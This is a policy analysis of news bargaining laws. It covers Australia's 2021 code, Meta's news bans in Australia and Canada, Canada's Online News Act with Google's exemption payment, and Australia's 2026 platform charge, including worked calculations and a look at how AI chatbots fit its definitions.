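Suppose the panel thinks a fair price is 5. If the platform offers 2 and the publisher asks for 10, the publisher gets 2 because the platform's figure is closer to 5. If the publisher had asked for 7, it would have received 7. Neither side knows what the panel thinks, so the two offers may end up close enough for a settlement.

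The panel must weigh what each side gains from the other, the publisher's cost of producing news, the platform's cost of carrying it, and whether a payment would unduly burden the platform. It must also account for the imbalance of bargaining power, which according to the memorandum means imagining the deal the two would have made without that imbalance. Google wanted ordinary arbitration based on comparable deals, but publishers had made the existing deals from a weak position, and prices based on those deals would have kept them at a disadvantage.

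The panel cannot order a publisher to pay a platform. Parliament ruled this out deliberately, according to the Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the code's first year. The publisher in the earlier bargaining example ended up paying 2.5, but under the code at worst it would have paid nothing.

### Google's threat and Facebook's ban

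In *Mel Silva's opening statement to the Senate Economics Committee Inquiry* (Silva, 2021), Google's managing director in Australia warned on 22 January 2021, while the bill was before Parliament, that Google would have "no real choice" but to stop offering Search in the country. Silva objected mainly to paying for links and snippets, which Google thought would set an untenable precedent. Google proposed applying the code to News Showcase instead of Search.

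DW's *Google threatens to block search engine in Australia* (2021) reported that Google handled about 95% of Australian searches, by Google's own figure. Blocking the search engine would have meant giving up its whole Australian search business, including searches unrelated to news, to avoid paying for news. That would make sense only if Google expected other countries to copy the law, and Google did not carry out the threat.

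Facebook had much less to lose by leaving, because it could drop news and keep everything else. It did so on 18 February, Australian time. Easton (2021), Facebook's managing director for the region, defended the decision in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*. He wrote that news was less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds, and that Facebook had sent Australian publishers about 5.1 billion visits in the previous year, worth an estimated A$407 million to them, or about 8 cents a visit. The estimate is Facebook's own, so it deserves some suspicion, but Spain's competition authority had made much the same argument in 2014.

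Publishers in Australia could no longer post anything on their Facebook pages. Australians could not see or share any news, including foreign news, and people abroad could not share Australian news. Blocking only the Australian publishers that stood to be paid would have been hard to reconcile with the bill's rule against discrimination, which may explain why the ban was so broad.

Facebook's news ban also blocked pages that weren't news. SBS News' *'Irresponsible': The Facebook news ban has blocked official health information* listed the Bureau of Meteorology, Western Australia's fire and emergency department and several state health authorities. Even Facebook's own page appeared to be restricted. The weather bureau's page had more than 909,000 followers and Queensland Health's more than 600,000, according to The New Daily (2021). Forecasters were warning that day of catastrophic fire danger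 in Western Australia and flooding rain in far north Queensland.

InDaily Queensland's *Facebook condemned for shock shutdown as it begins collateral damage clean-up* (2021) reported that Facebook had restored the emergency pages at about noon, but that the pages of charities, arts organisations, community groups and the Tasmanian and Australian Capital Territory governments were still blank. Facebook said it hadn't meant to block government pages and blamed the bill for not defining news clearly. The bill defines covered news broadly, as content that "reports, investigates or explains current issues or events of interest to Australians", which could arguably include a flood warning. But the memorandum excludes information that governments, health bodies, charities and community organisations publish to inform the public, and one of its examples is a website of weather alerts. Because a memorandum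 is only a guide to interpretation, Facebook had some excuse for caution, but little for blocking a fire service.

In 2022 whistleblowers alleged that Facebook had used the overblocking as a negotiating tactic, and that executives knew the process for identifying news was so broad that it would probably hit government pages, according to Whistleblower Network News, which drew on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Facebook called this false and attributed the overblocking to a technical error. The quick restoration proves neither account, but it suggests that Facebook could have told a health department from a newspaper before the ban.

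### The amendments that ended the ban

On 23 February the government announced changes to the bill, and Facebook agreed to restore news. The Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) lists four changes. The Treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. The platform would get a month's notice. Paying publishers different amounts in the ordinary course of business would not count as discrimination. Mediation would come before arbitration.

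The first change mattered most, because it let a platform avoid designation by signing enough deals with publishers of its choice. That gave platforms a strong reason to pay the publishers whose complaints would most influence the Treasurer, and much less reason to pay a city guide or a health newsletter. Arbitration would have been open to every registered publisher, whatever its influence.

The Act does not specify how large a "significant contribution" is, or how many publishers must share in it. The Treasury defended this in 2022, arguing that the uncertainty may have pushed platforms to sign more deals than they thought necessary. That may be true of Google, which was still signing deals in May 2022, but it fits Meta, Facebook's parent company, less well, because Meta appeared to stop negotiating in the second half of 2021.

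The same announcement included a less noticed promise that the explanatory memorandum would confirm the code applies only to the extent that a platform makes news available. Facebook had just removed news, and the government persuaded it to restore the news partly by confirming that a platform without news owes nothing under the code.

### Who got a deal

No Treasurer has designated a platform, according to ACMA's *News media bargaining code*, so no publisher has taken one to arbitration under the code. The memorandum's cost estimate of A$10.5 million to A$13 million a year had assumed that the Treasurer would designate two platforms and that 100 to 200 news businesses would take part, but 34 had registered by late 2022.

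Platforms instead signed private contracts, some before the Act passed. UTS (2026) puts the total at around 36. The Treasury counted 23 with Google and 13 with Meta, and the table shows part of its list.

| News business | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, Nine, Seven West Media | Yes | Yes |
| ABC (public broadcaster) | Yes | Yes |
| Guardian Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Country Press Australia (regional papers) | Yes | Yes |
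| Network Ten | No | Yes |
| SBS (multicultural public broadcaster) | Yes | No |
| The Conversation (articles by academics) | Yes | No |
| Public Interest Publishers Alliance (24 small publishers) | Yes | No |

Most estimates put the deals at A$200 million to A$250 million a year, with about A$70 million of that from Meta. The Treasury's 2025 consultation paper repeats these figures and explains that secrecy clauses make them impossible to verify, though nobody has given the department information that contradicts them. If the estimates are right, Google paid A$130 million to A$180 million a year.

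How the money was divided is less clear. Australian newspapers reported in 2021 that Google would pay Nine and Seven around A$30 million a year each. If that is right, these two companies received between a third and nearly half of Google's money. News Corp's contract with Google was global, so its Australian part is even harder to estimate. Dividing Meta's A$70 million by 13 gives an average of A$5.4 million, but that average is a poor guide to what any regional paper received.

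Small publishers did best when they bargained together. Country Press Australia got the ACCC's permission to negotiate with Google and Meta for its members. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, also got permission to negotiate for the 24 small publishers that signed with Google. The trade body for commercial radio reported that 90% of networks had no deal with Google and 95% had none with Meta.

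SBS began preliminary talks with Meta in February 2021. In July Meta said it would not negotiate, and SBS told the Treasury that it had received no explanation. The Conversation also reported that Meta had refused without giving a reason. Meta said in its submission that its budget for such agreements was limited, so some news businesses would inevitably go without. Both SBS and The Conversation had registered under the code, which gave them the right to bargain with any platform the Treasurer designated. But publishers could be paid without registering, and none of the biggest recipients, including News Corp, Nine, Seven and the ABC, was on the register at the end of October 2022.

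### What newsrooms did with the money

The ABC told the Treasury that it had created 57 regional positions, with reporters in 19 places, ten of which had none before. Guardian Australia's newsroom grew by more than 40 journalists, though the company said the deals did not pay directly for all of them. Solstice Media, a smaller publisher, hired three. SBS and Nine also reported hiring but gave no numbers.

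At an assumed cost of A$150,000 each, these jobs, about a hundred in all, would account for A$15 million a year out of payments of at least A$200 million. The rest may have gone to other journalism, salaries that publishers would otherwise have cut, debt or shareholders. Outsiders can't tell, because the contracts are confidential and publishers don't have to report how they spend the money.

The journalists' union and several academics wanted publishers to disclose how they spent the payments or to commit the money to public interest journalism. The Treasury disagreed because it saw the payments as the price of something publishers supply, and no one would tell a business how to spend its ordinary income. That view is consistent with a law based on competition policy, but harder to reconcile with the government's public reason for the law, that democracy needs journalism.

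The deals also widened the gap between publishers. Publishers without deals complained that competitors with platform money could outbid them for staff and technology. The Treasury replied that the code's purpose was to correct unequal bargaining power, and that grants were a better way to help small publishers.

### What the Treasury concluded

The 2022 review called the code a success to date, mainly because the platforms would probably not have signed these agreements without it. Nine doubted that many, if any, deals would have happened otherwise, and Guardian Australia said that publishers were having meaningful licensing talks for the first time in many years. Both had been paid and had an interest in keeping the code. But Google and Facebook had resisted paying for links and then signed within months of facing compulsory arbitration, which supports the publishers' account.

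The Treasury assessed the code without seeing any of the contracts. It knew how many deals there were, and with whom, but not whether the payments were fair, which the code was meant to ensure. It suggested that the government consider whether the ACCC should have powers to obtain such information.

Some publishers wanted the Treasurer to ignore existing deals when deciding whether to designate a platform. The Treasury warned against this, partly because some publishers believed their contracts would end automatically if the Treasurer designated the platform. Designating a platform to help SBS could then have cost Nine and News Corp the income from their deals, at least until they had gone through bargaining and arbitration themselves. Publishers with deals therefore had good reason to prefer that the Treasurer threaten designation without carrying it out.

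The review also found that the code had no formal way of assessing which other platforms it should cover. The Act deliberately leaves "digital platform" undefined, so a Treasurer could designate a service that did not exist in 2021. Guardian Australia wanted Apple covered, and television companies suggested YouTube, TikTok and Twitter. The Treasury proposed regular ACCC reports on the question. The broad wording meant Parliament did not have to amend the law for every new service, but someone still had to monitor the market and decide when to use it. The code's registration tests have also lasted. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) notes that deals count against the new Australian charge only if they are with businesses registered under those tests.

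The Treasury expected most of the contracts to expire within two or three years, and thought a critical test of the code would be how many new agreements followed.

### Meta leaves

Meta's contracts ran for three years. In March 2024 the company announced it would not renew them and would close the Facebook News tab in Australia, as it had in France. It said the number of people using the tab in Australia and the United States had fallen by more than 80% in a year.

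The Treasurer could now have designated Meta, since its contribution to the news industry was about to end. But Meta was already blocking news in Canada because of a similar law, and in June 2024 it told a parliamentary committee on social media that it would not rule out doing the same in Australia. The committee had been set up in May and was examining the lapsed deals. In October it recommended looking for ways to supplement the code, including a levy on platforms.

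Designation could not have forced Meta to keep news on its services. Because the code covers links, Meta would have had to block every news link users shared, as it did in 2021, to avoid paying. Publishers would then have lost their visitors from Facebook as well as the A$70 million a year. The 2025 consultation paper points out that this would hurt every Australian publisher, with or without a deal, and especially small ones that depend on platforms to reach readers.

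The threat of designation worked on Meta in 2021 because the company then had more to gain by paying. It was buying content for a product it wanted to launch, and it wanted to prevent a law that other countries might copy. By 2024 it was closing the product, and Canada had copied the law anyway. Its remaining reason to pay was to keep news in the main feed, which Meta seems to have valued at less than an arbitrator's likely award.

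The government did not designate Meta. In December 2024 it announced a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, and in August 2026 it described withdrawal as a loophole in the 2021 code that the charge had fixed. The drafters had known about the loophole. The code's explanatory memorandum listed among its costs that platforms could restrict or withdraw their services to limit what they owed, and the drafters responded with concessions on trade secrets, user data and the arbitration criteria. These concessions made the code easier for platforms to accept without making it more expensive to leave.

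For three years, the code worked without anyone having to use its arbitration panels. It got Australian newsrooms far more money, and far sooner, than the German or Spanish laws got for newsrooms there. But around 30% of the money came from Meta, which could stop paying whenever it decided it no longer needed news.

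## Canada's Online News Act and Meta's news ban

Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023, while Australian newsrooms were still receiving money from Google and Meta. The Act kept the Australian sequence of negotiation, mediation and final-offer arbitration, but changed how a platform comes under the law. Within two months, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and the block is still in place.

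### Coverage without a minister

Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) defines a "digital news intermediary" as an online platform, such as a search engine or social network, that makes news available to people in Canada. The law automatically applies to any intermediary with a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses, judged by its size, strategic advantage and market prominence. The company must then report itself to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The law does not cover private messaging services.

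| | Australia, 2021 | Canada, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a platform is covered | The Treasurer, by designation | Nobody: the Act applies once a platform meets its criteria |
| How a platform that carries news avoids arbitration | Enough deals to persuade the Treasurer | An exemption order from the CRTC, for up to five years |
| Does a link count as making news available? | Yes | Yes |
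| What a platform without news owes | Nothing | Nothing |

Automatic coverage is attractive because no minister can spare a company for political reasons, but it also removed the threat of designation, which had pushed the platforms into deals in Australia.

An exemption in Canada requires much more than the Australian deals did. The platform's agreements must provide fair compensation, and part of the money must support local, regional and national news. The agreements must also reach every province and territory and benefit a significant portion of independent local outlets, Indigenous outlets and outlets serving French or English minorities. A few contracts with the largest publishers would not qualify. Continuing to carry news therefore cost more in Canada than in Australia, and removing it was just as easy.

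Under Canada's Online News Act, a platform makes news available if it reproduces any portion of it or facilitates access to it "by any means, including an index, aggregation or ranking". That covers bare links, so a platform could not avoid the Act by cutting snippets, as Google had done in Germany. But a platform that shows no news or news links is not a digital news intermediary, so it has nothing to report or negotiate. iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Won’t Punish Facebook for Blocking News Links, Regulator Says* (2025) summarises the law professor Michael Geist's view that a platform can lawfully stop the links, sign agreements or go to arbitration, which no company chose.

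### What the ban did to outlets and readers

Meta completed its block on news in Canada on 9 August 2023, four months before the Act came into force. The block covered both foreign and Canadian news. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau asked the company to reverse it during a severe wildfire season, but it did not. Publishers and broadcasters asked the Competition Bureau to stop the ban. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters' *News publishers and broadcasters call for Competition Bureau investigation into news blocking* put Meta's share of the Canadian social media market at more than 70%.

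Most of the evidence on the ban's effects comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. Its study *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) covers posts from 987 Canadian news outlets' Facebook pages between June and December 2023. After the ban, national outlets lost about 64% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) and local outlets about 85%. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September.

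The researchers also followed 589 public Facebook groups about politics or local communities, chosen because their members often shared news links. The ban should have hurt these groups most, but members posted and reacted as much as before. In a sample of 60 groups, the number of people posting also held steady. Some members shared screenshots of articles instead of links. The screenshots were fewer than the links had been, but they drew about as much engagement in total.

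This suggests that the platform in the opening bargaining example loses little by dropping news. The study measured activity in groups rather than advertising revenue and had no comparison country, so it cannot measure the loss. But Meta has had more than three years to notice a loss, and it has not resumed carrying news on the Act's terms.

A year into the ban, *Old News, New Reality*, a Media Ecosystem Observatory study by Sara Parker, Christopher Ross and colleagues, compared a few weeks in early summer 2023 with the same weeks of 2024 across five platforms. Engagement with Canadian outlets had fallen by 85% on Facebook and Instagram and by 43% overall, because gains on the other platforms were small. Of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting there, though they had not necessarily closed. The study also estimates that Canadians saw 11 million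 fewer news posts a day, but this figure is rough because it relies on American ratios of views to engagement.

The federal heritage department, which is responsible for the Act, partly funds the Observatory. That is a reason to treat the Observatory's conclusions with some care, but its counts need less because they came from Meta's own data tool. Meta welcomed the first study as confirmation that people use its platforms without news, according to The Star's *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024).

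*The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses almost nine million posts from 856 news organisations to compare the six months before the ban with the six months after. Engagement across all platforms fell by 89% in both rural areas and mid-sized cities, against 48% in large cities. The researchers acknowledge that financial trouble at companies that own many local papers may explain some of this. News organisations also posted 55% less on X, which had no ban, between 2023 and 2025, but that decline sped up only in late 2024, too late to explain the losses in the first six months. Rural outlets had few alternatives to Facebook. By 2025, fewer than 5% of them were on YouTube, and fewer than 5% were on TikTok.

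Most Canadians didn't notice the ban. In the July 2024 survey, 22% knew about it, and in the 2026 study, 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users did. Among those who knew, 45% said they had started going directly to news websites, though they are probably keener on news than people who didn't notice the ban. The 2024 study found no sign of people moving to news on other platforms, but it counted likes and shares, which would miss visits to a newspaper's own site.

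The evidence on whether unreliable sources filled the gap is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found for Reuters that such sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the ban to 6.9% in the 90 days after. But Parker and colleagues found that in political groups, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% of all links to 1.4%. Both results can be right. If engagement with unreliable sources stays the same while engagement with everything else falls by 70%, which is in line with outlets' losses, the unreliable share rises from 2.2% to 6.9%. Canadians may have seen no more unreliable material than before, but much less good reporting.

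None of these studies counted visits to news sites or measured revenue, so their figures can't be compared with the 8% to 14% loss of visits in Spain.

### Google's C$100 million

Google had also threatened to remove news, but it made a deal while the government was still writing the Act's regulations. In late 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, to one body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, to distribute to news businesses. On 7 June 2024, Google told the regulator, the CRTC, that the Act applied to its search engine and requested an exemption (CRTC, 2024). BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC exempts Google from Online News Act for five years* (2024) reported that the CRTC granted the exemption on 28 October and gave Google 60 days to pay the first instalment. According to CKOM, one condition was that more news businesses could join the collective.

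The regulations divide the money according to how many journalists each business employs. Broadcasters employ many of the country's journalists and would have received much of the fund, so the regulations cap private broadcasters' share at 30% together and that of the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at 7%. This left at least C$63 million of the first C$100 million for newspapers and online outlets. According to Policy Options, the money began to reach newsrooms in March 2025, 21 months after the Act passed.

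Google seems to have paid less in Canada than in Australia. Its C$100 million a year is about A$105 million at the exchange rate Policy Options uses. The usual estimates imply that Google paid A$130 million to A$180 million a year to publishers in Australia, which has two thirds of Canada's population. The Canadian total is public, though, while the Australian total has to be estimated. The Canadian rules also send money to outlets that might never have got a private contract, such as small independent television stations.

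The exemption gave Google certainty, because it deals with one collective instead of hundreds of publishers and no arbitrator can raise the price before the exemption expires. Google's later European trial found that removing news caused almost no revenue loss, so the company may have paid the C$100 million as much to avoid conflict with the government and limit what other countries might ask for as to get news.

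### Is there still news on Facebook?

The law's supporters could argue from the screenshots that Meta still makes news available, and that the Act therefore still applies. The CRTC asked Meta about this in October 2024. Meta answered that it was taking "robust steps" to stay outside the Act's definition. It blocks the pages of news outlets and stops users from posting links to their sites. In December 2025 CRTC staff noted these steps and promised to keep monitoring, but did not decide whether Meta was making news available.

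Two months later, fifteen independent television stations from Newfoundland to British Columbia tried to force a decision. LITS's *Application of the local independent television station group* (2026) asks the CRTC to list Facebook and Instagram under the Act, and treats Meta as already obliged to bargain. The stations attached examples of users posting the stations' stories, including as YouTube links. They also found links to competitors' news that Meta had allowed while blocking theirs. They argue that a single post is enough for the Act to apply because it sets no minimum volume of news.

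Meta's lawyer replied that the company is not an operator under the Act and would take no further steps, according to CFJC Today. In April 2026 the CRTC was still deciding which documents belonged on the record. The media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) calculated in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* that the application had been waiting 290 days by 21 November.

The stations have a good case on the wording alone, because a screenshot does reproduce a portion of an article. But if the CRTC accepts it, no social network could leave the Act's scope by blocking news, since some users will always get round the block. The regulator may hesitate to read the Act that way when the definition so plainly lets platforms leave. Even if the stations win, they might not receive much. They concede that the volume of news could affect the payment, and an arbitrator would probably award little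 for stray screenshots. Meta could then respond by policing screenshots more strictly.

### An exemption through trade talks

The United States has named the Act as a trade irritant, as Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban* (2026) noted in January. In November, Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Ottawa and Meta had been close to an agreement before Canada broke off trade talks with Washington in August. In exchange for an exemption, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective. The culture minister, Marc Miller, called the discussions confidential, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026).

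The report rests on one anonymous source, and people with a stake in the outcome read it differently. *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift* (Legree, 2026) reported that the publishers' association, News Media Canada, had seen "zero evidence" in August that the government was giving up on the Act. The association's chief executive still doubted the story in November. Earlier in November, Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, had told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year, very likely through the trade talks. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) treats her remarks as a pressure tactic and infers that Meta expects the government to weaken the Act or, more likely, repeal it, as it did with its digital services tax in 2025. That precedent is the best reason to take the reports seriously.

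An exemption without payment would be hard to fit into the current Act. The CRTC may grant one only if agreements with news businesses provide fair compensation "for the news content that is made available by the intermediary". Meta's planned deals would pay selected publishers for material used in its AI products, according to howardalaw, which is different from paying for the news on Facebook. The Act does allow an interim exemption of up to a year while a platform works towards the criteria. For a longer exemption, the government would probably need Parliament to amend the Act, or the CRTC, which is supposed to be independent, to interpret it generously.

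Unifor, a large Canadian union whose members include media workers, wrote to Miller on 2 December. In Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), its president, Lana Payne, argued that any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. The letter does not address the risk that exempting Meta without payment could cost publishers money they already receive, since Google would then have little reason to renew at C$100 million.

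Gabrielle Gallant, a former press secretary in Ontario Liberal governments, calls for repeal of the act in Policy Options, even though it would hand Meta a victory, because influencers and unverified video have replaced reporting in people's feeds. The studies support her on the loss of local reporting, but much less on influencers. Parker and colleagues found no rise in engagement with political commentators' pages after the ban. Repeal would also remove the legal basis for Google's payments, and Gallant does not say exactly what would replace them.

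### Too late, and tied to links?

The Act was "born middle-aged", according to howardalaw. Publishers began lobbying for it in 2017, Parliament passed it in 2023, and Google's money arrived in 2025, when Google was already rebuilding search around AI answers.

The delay probably cost Canadian publishers some money. If Canada had passed its law in 2021, when Meta was still signing contracts with Australian publishers, Canadian publishers might have won similar contracts. But the Australian contracts lasted only three years, so an earlier Act might have brought Canadian publishers a few years of payments and then the same ban.

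The complaint about hyperlinks describes the politics of the Act better than its text. Access "by any means" doesn't require a link, and an AI answer that copies a sentence from an article reproduces a portion of it. An answer that only restates the facts is a harder case. So is a chatbot that gives no links, because nobody has tested whether it counts as an "online communications platform". Google's exemption covers its search engine, so its Gemini chatbot could in principle be covered separately. The CRTC has shown little interest in questions like these and has spent more than two years on whether screenshots count under the Act.

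In a 2026 report quoted by howardalaw, members of Parliament on the Heritage committee recommended that the government uphold the Online News Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it for the effects of AI on news media. Neither recommendation binds the cabinet. Publishers have a more immediate worry, since Meta changed its terms of service this autumn and some thought the new wording would let it copy business users' websites to train AI. Meta revised the wording and said its use of web crawlers had not changed, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta’s new terms of service*.

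Google's payment is more dated than the Act's definitions, because it rises with inflation regardless of how Google uses journalism. When the exemption expires in 2029, Google can argue that fewer Canadians reach news through its links, and publishers can argue that its AI answers use their reporting without sending them readers. The CRTC would then have to decide what fair compensation means for a product that was barely on the market when Parliament wrote the test.

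## Australia's second attempt, the 2026 charge on platforms

Under both Canada's Act and Australia's 2021 code, a platform that dropped news owed publishers nothing. Australia closed this gap with the News Bargaining Incentive, in force since 27 August 2026. Large platforms now owe a charge whether or not they carry news, and they can reduce it, even to zero, by paying Australian news businesses. The government passes whatever it collects on to the news sector.

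### Who owes the charge

The charge is 2.75% of a corporate group's Australian digital advertising revenue. According to KPMG's summary, *Australia* (2026), to be liable a group must run either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search service with more than 10 million, and its advertising revenue from those services must exceed A$250 million. Legislators expected Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn to qualify. Messaging apps, email and online games don't count as social media, according to Johnson Winter Slattery.

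A last-minute government amendment raised the rate from 2.5%, and Parliament passed the package on 20 August. Many reports give the old rate, including *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) and *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (Gray, 2026).

The charge for each financial year is based on revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 charge uses 2024–25 revenue. A growing platform therefore pays less than 2.75% of its current revenue. Australian internet advertising grew 11.5% in 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). A platform growing at that pace would pay about 2.2% of its current revenue.

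### A worked example

Suppose a platform earned A$4 billion from advertising in the relevant year. Its charge would be 2.75% of that, or A$110 million. Each dollar the platform spends on deals with larger publishers reduces the charge by A$1.50. Each dollar it spends on deals with small or medium publishers, broadly those with turnover under A$50 million, reduces it by A$2.

spending needed = charge ÷ offset rate

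The platform can clear the A$110 million charge by paying A$73.3 million to larger publishers (110 ÷ 1.5) or A$55 million to small ones (110 ÷ 2). It must sign deals with at least eight news groups, and its deals with any one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge, here A$27.5 million. It reaches that limit by paying A$18.3 million to one larger publisher or A$13.75 million to one small publisher. The platform can pay a publisher more, but the excess counts only towards later years.

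| Platform's response (A$ million) | Paid in deals | Charge owed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Eight larger publishers, full amount | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Eight small publishers, full amount | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Eight larger publishers, half the amount | 36.7 | 55 | 91.7 |
| Seven larger publishers, full amount | 73.3 | 110 | 183.3 |

According to some reports, a platform needs eight deals to clear the whole charge. According to KPMG, however, a platform with fewer than eight gets no offset and can't carry the spending forward. An eighth deal worth a few thousand dollars could therefore save this platform A$110 million, so a careful company would sign nine or ten.

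Income tax widens the cost gap between making deals with publishers and paying the charge. The charge is not deductible, according to the ATO, but AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) reported that platforms can deduct what they pay publishers. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, A$73.3 million of deals would cost a profitable platform A$51.3 million after tax, less than half the charge.

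If the platform refused every deal, publishers as a group would receive A$110 million instead of A$73.3 million, but no publisher can bring that about alone. The distribution scheme shares out 90% of the money by headcount, so a publisher that employs a fifth of the eligible journalists would receive A$19.8 million if the platform signed no deals. That is slightly more than the A$18.3 million that a deal with it could count for. If it turned down a deal while its rivals' deals cleared the other three quarters of the charge, it would receive only about A$5 million.

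The platform may not need that publisher, since it can offset the full charge through deals at the maximum with four larger groups and token deals with four more. The law largely sets how much platforms pay but lets them choose which publishers receive the money.

### How the government shares out the money

The government distributes the charge under a separate law, the News Journalism Payments Act, which UTS described when Parliament passed it. A tenth comes off the top. Half of that goes to Australian Associated Press (AAP), a newswire that supplies other outlets, and half to grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. The communications department divides the remaining 90% among registered news businesses that apply:

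payment = fund × publisher's weighted editorial workers ÷ all applicants' weighted editorial workers

Each worker normally counts as one. The weight rises to 1.2 at businesses that have revenue below A$50 million, are regional or remote, or serve diverse communities. In a hypothetical case where A$99 million were available and applicants had 6,000 weighted workers between them, each weighted worker would bring in A$16,500. A country newspaper's ten reporters would count as 12, so it would receive A$198,000.

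Reporters, editors and freelancers count, but presenters and opinion writers do not. The opposition wanted to include commentators because senior journalists often write both news and opinion. Publishers that take money from the fund must maintain their editorial headcount the following year and report in detail to the department. Failing to report carries a civil penalty of A$43,680. The reporting duty applies only to the fund, so publishers can keep secret how they spend money from private deals.

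### How the charge changed between April and August

The government published a draft on 28 April 2026 and changed the main numbers three times before the bill passed.

| | April draft | 3 August | 12 August | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue counted | All Australian revenue | Digital advertising | Digital advertising | Digital advertising |
| Age of that revenue | Three years | Three years | Two years | Two years |
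| News groups required | Four | Six | Eight | Eight |
| Most that one group can offset | 25% | About 17% | 25% | 25% |

The platforms gained most from the narrower revenue base. The assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said in an interview that the aim was to target "the part of the business which uses the news" (Treasury Ministers, 2026). The government raised the rate at the same time so that the deals would bring in about the same amount. It also dropped an exemption for professional networks, which brought LinkedIn into scope.

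The large publishers objected to the 3 August version. Michael Miller, head of News Corp in Australia, said it would "gut the incentive" to strike fair deals. Nine also criticised it, and industry estimates suggested that some large groups' existing deals could lose up to 40% of their value (Gosby, 2026, *Labor shifts News Bargaining Initiative after media backlash*). Nine days later the prime minister agreed changes with the opposition leader, Angus Taylor. For the example's A$4 billion, the 3 August version would have counted at most A$11.1 million of spending on one large publisher, compared with A$18.3 million in the final law.

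Small publishers wanted more deals. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that Country Press Australia, which represents regional newspapers, welcomed the move from four groups to eight. Independent and Green members proposed amendments to increase small publishers' share of the distribution fund and open its grants to businesses with revenue up to A$20 million, but Parliament rejected them.

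The last increase, to 2.75%, came from the opposition. Sarah Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, said that the Treasury expected a 2.5% charge to produce deals worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, compared with at least A$250 million under the old code. The increase would lift that range by a tenth, to between A$220 million and A$275 million. The switch to more recent revenue received less attention but mattered about as much, since with revenue growing 11.5% a year it raises the charge by another 11.5%.

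The government therefore set the rate mainly based on what publishers used to receive. This avoids the long dispute over how much platforms earn from news, but the rate has little justification beyond the sum it raises.

Henderson mentioned an alternative favoured by Rod Sims, the former head of Australia's competition regulator. Parliament could have amended the 2021 code to treat a platform as carrying news even after it had stopped. That would also have closed the gap, but arbitrators would then have had to price articles the platform no longer showed.

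### The first deadlines

The charge applies from the 2025–26 financial year, for company reporting periods that began on or after 1 January 2025. Google and Meta report by calendar year, so their first charge covers 2025, which ended before Parliament voted. The Australian Government counts a deal towards a reporting period only if the platform finalises it before that period ends. Meta, which had let its Australian contracts lapse, therefore cannot sign new deals that count for 2025.

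The government had announced the charge in December 2024, so the companies had some warning but could not have known the rate or how many deals they needed. Google kept many of its older contracts going. The transitional rules help Google because some deals with unregistered publishers count, and advertising or marketing can make up to 40% of a deal's value.

Returns for the first year are due by 31 December 2026, which is also the last day for Google and Meta to finalise deals that count for 2026. Payment is due within 21 days of the tax office's assessment. UTS expects the first year to leave significant money in the fund because some platforms had few or no qualifying deals in 2025.

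### When search engines turn into chatbots

According to Johnson Winter Slattery, the law excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, but not those that only use them to summarise results. KPMG describes the exclusion slightly differently, as applying to stand-alone AI services that generate answers without an underlying internet search. Under both descriptions, the law excludes a chatbot that answers from its training alone but covers a page of Google results with an AI summary on top.

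KPMG and the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery seem to disagree about whether the charge applies to a chatbot that searches the web and then writes an answer. It might under KPMG's description, because the chatbot runs a search, but it probably wouldn't under Johnson Winter Slattery's, because the chatbot relies mainly on its model. The law firm's description follows the definition more closely, so the charge probably doesn't apply to these chatbots.

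If a quarter of the example's A$4 billion moved from the search engine to a separate chatbot outside the definition, the charge would fall from A$110 million to A$82.5 million two years later. If the search engine itself gradually became a chatbot, the charge would stay at A$110 million until someone decided that it had started to rely primarily on language models, and would then drop to zero. The definition includes no way to measure "primarily". The tax office could reach opposite conclusions about the same product depending on whether it looked at the share of searches that a model answers or at whether the service would still be useful without the model.

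The tax commissioner can cancel the benefit of a scheme if its dominant purpose or principal effect is to reduce the charge. This power would probably cover a company that moved its advertisements into a chatbot to save money. It would be much harder to use against a company that redesigned its search engine because people preferred written answers.

The revenue base also favours AI companies. The April draft counted all of a group's Australian revenue, but the final law counts only advertising revenue. A company that sells only chatbot subscriptions would owe nothing even if Parliament extended the definition to cover chatbots.

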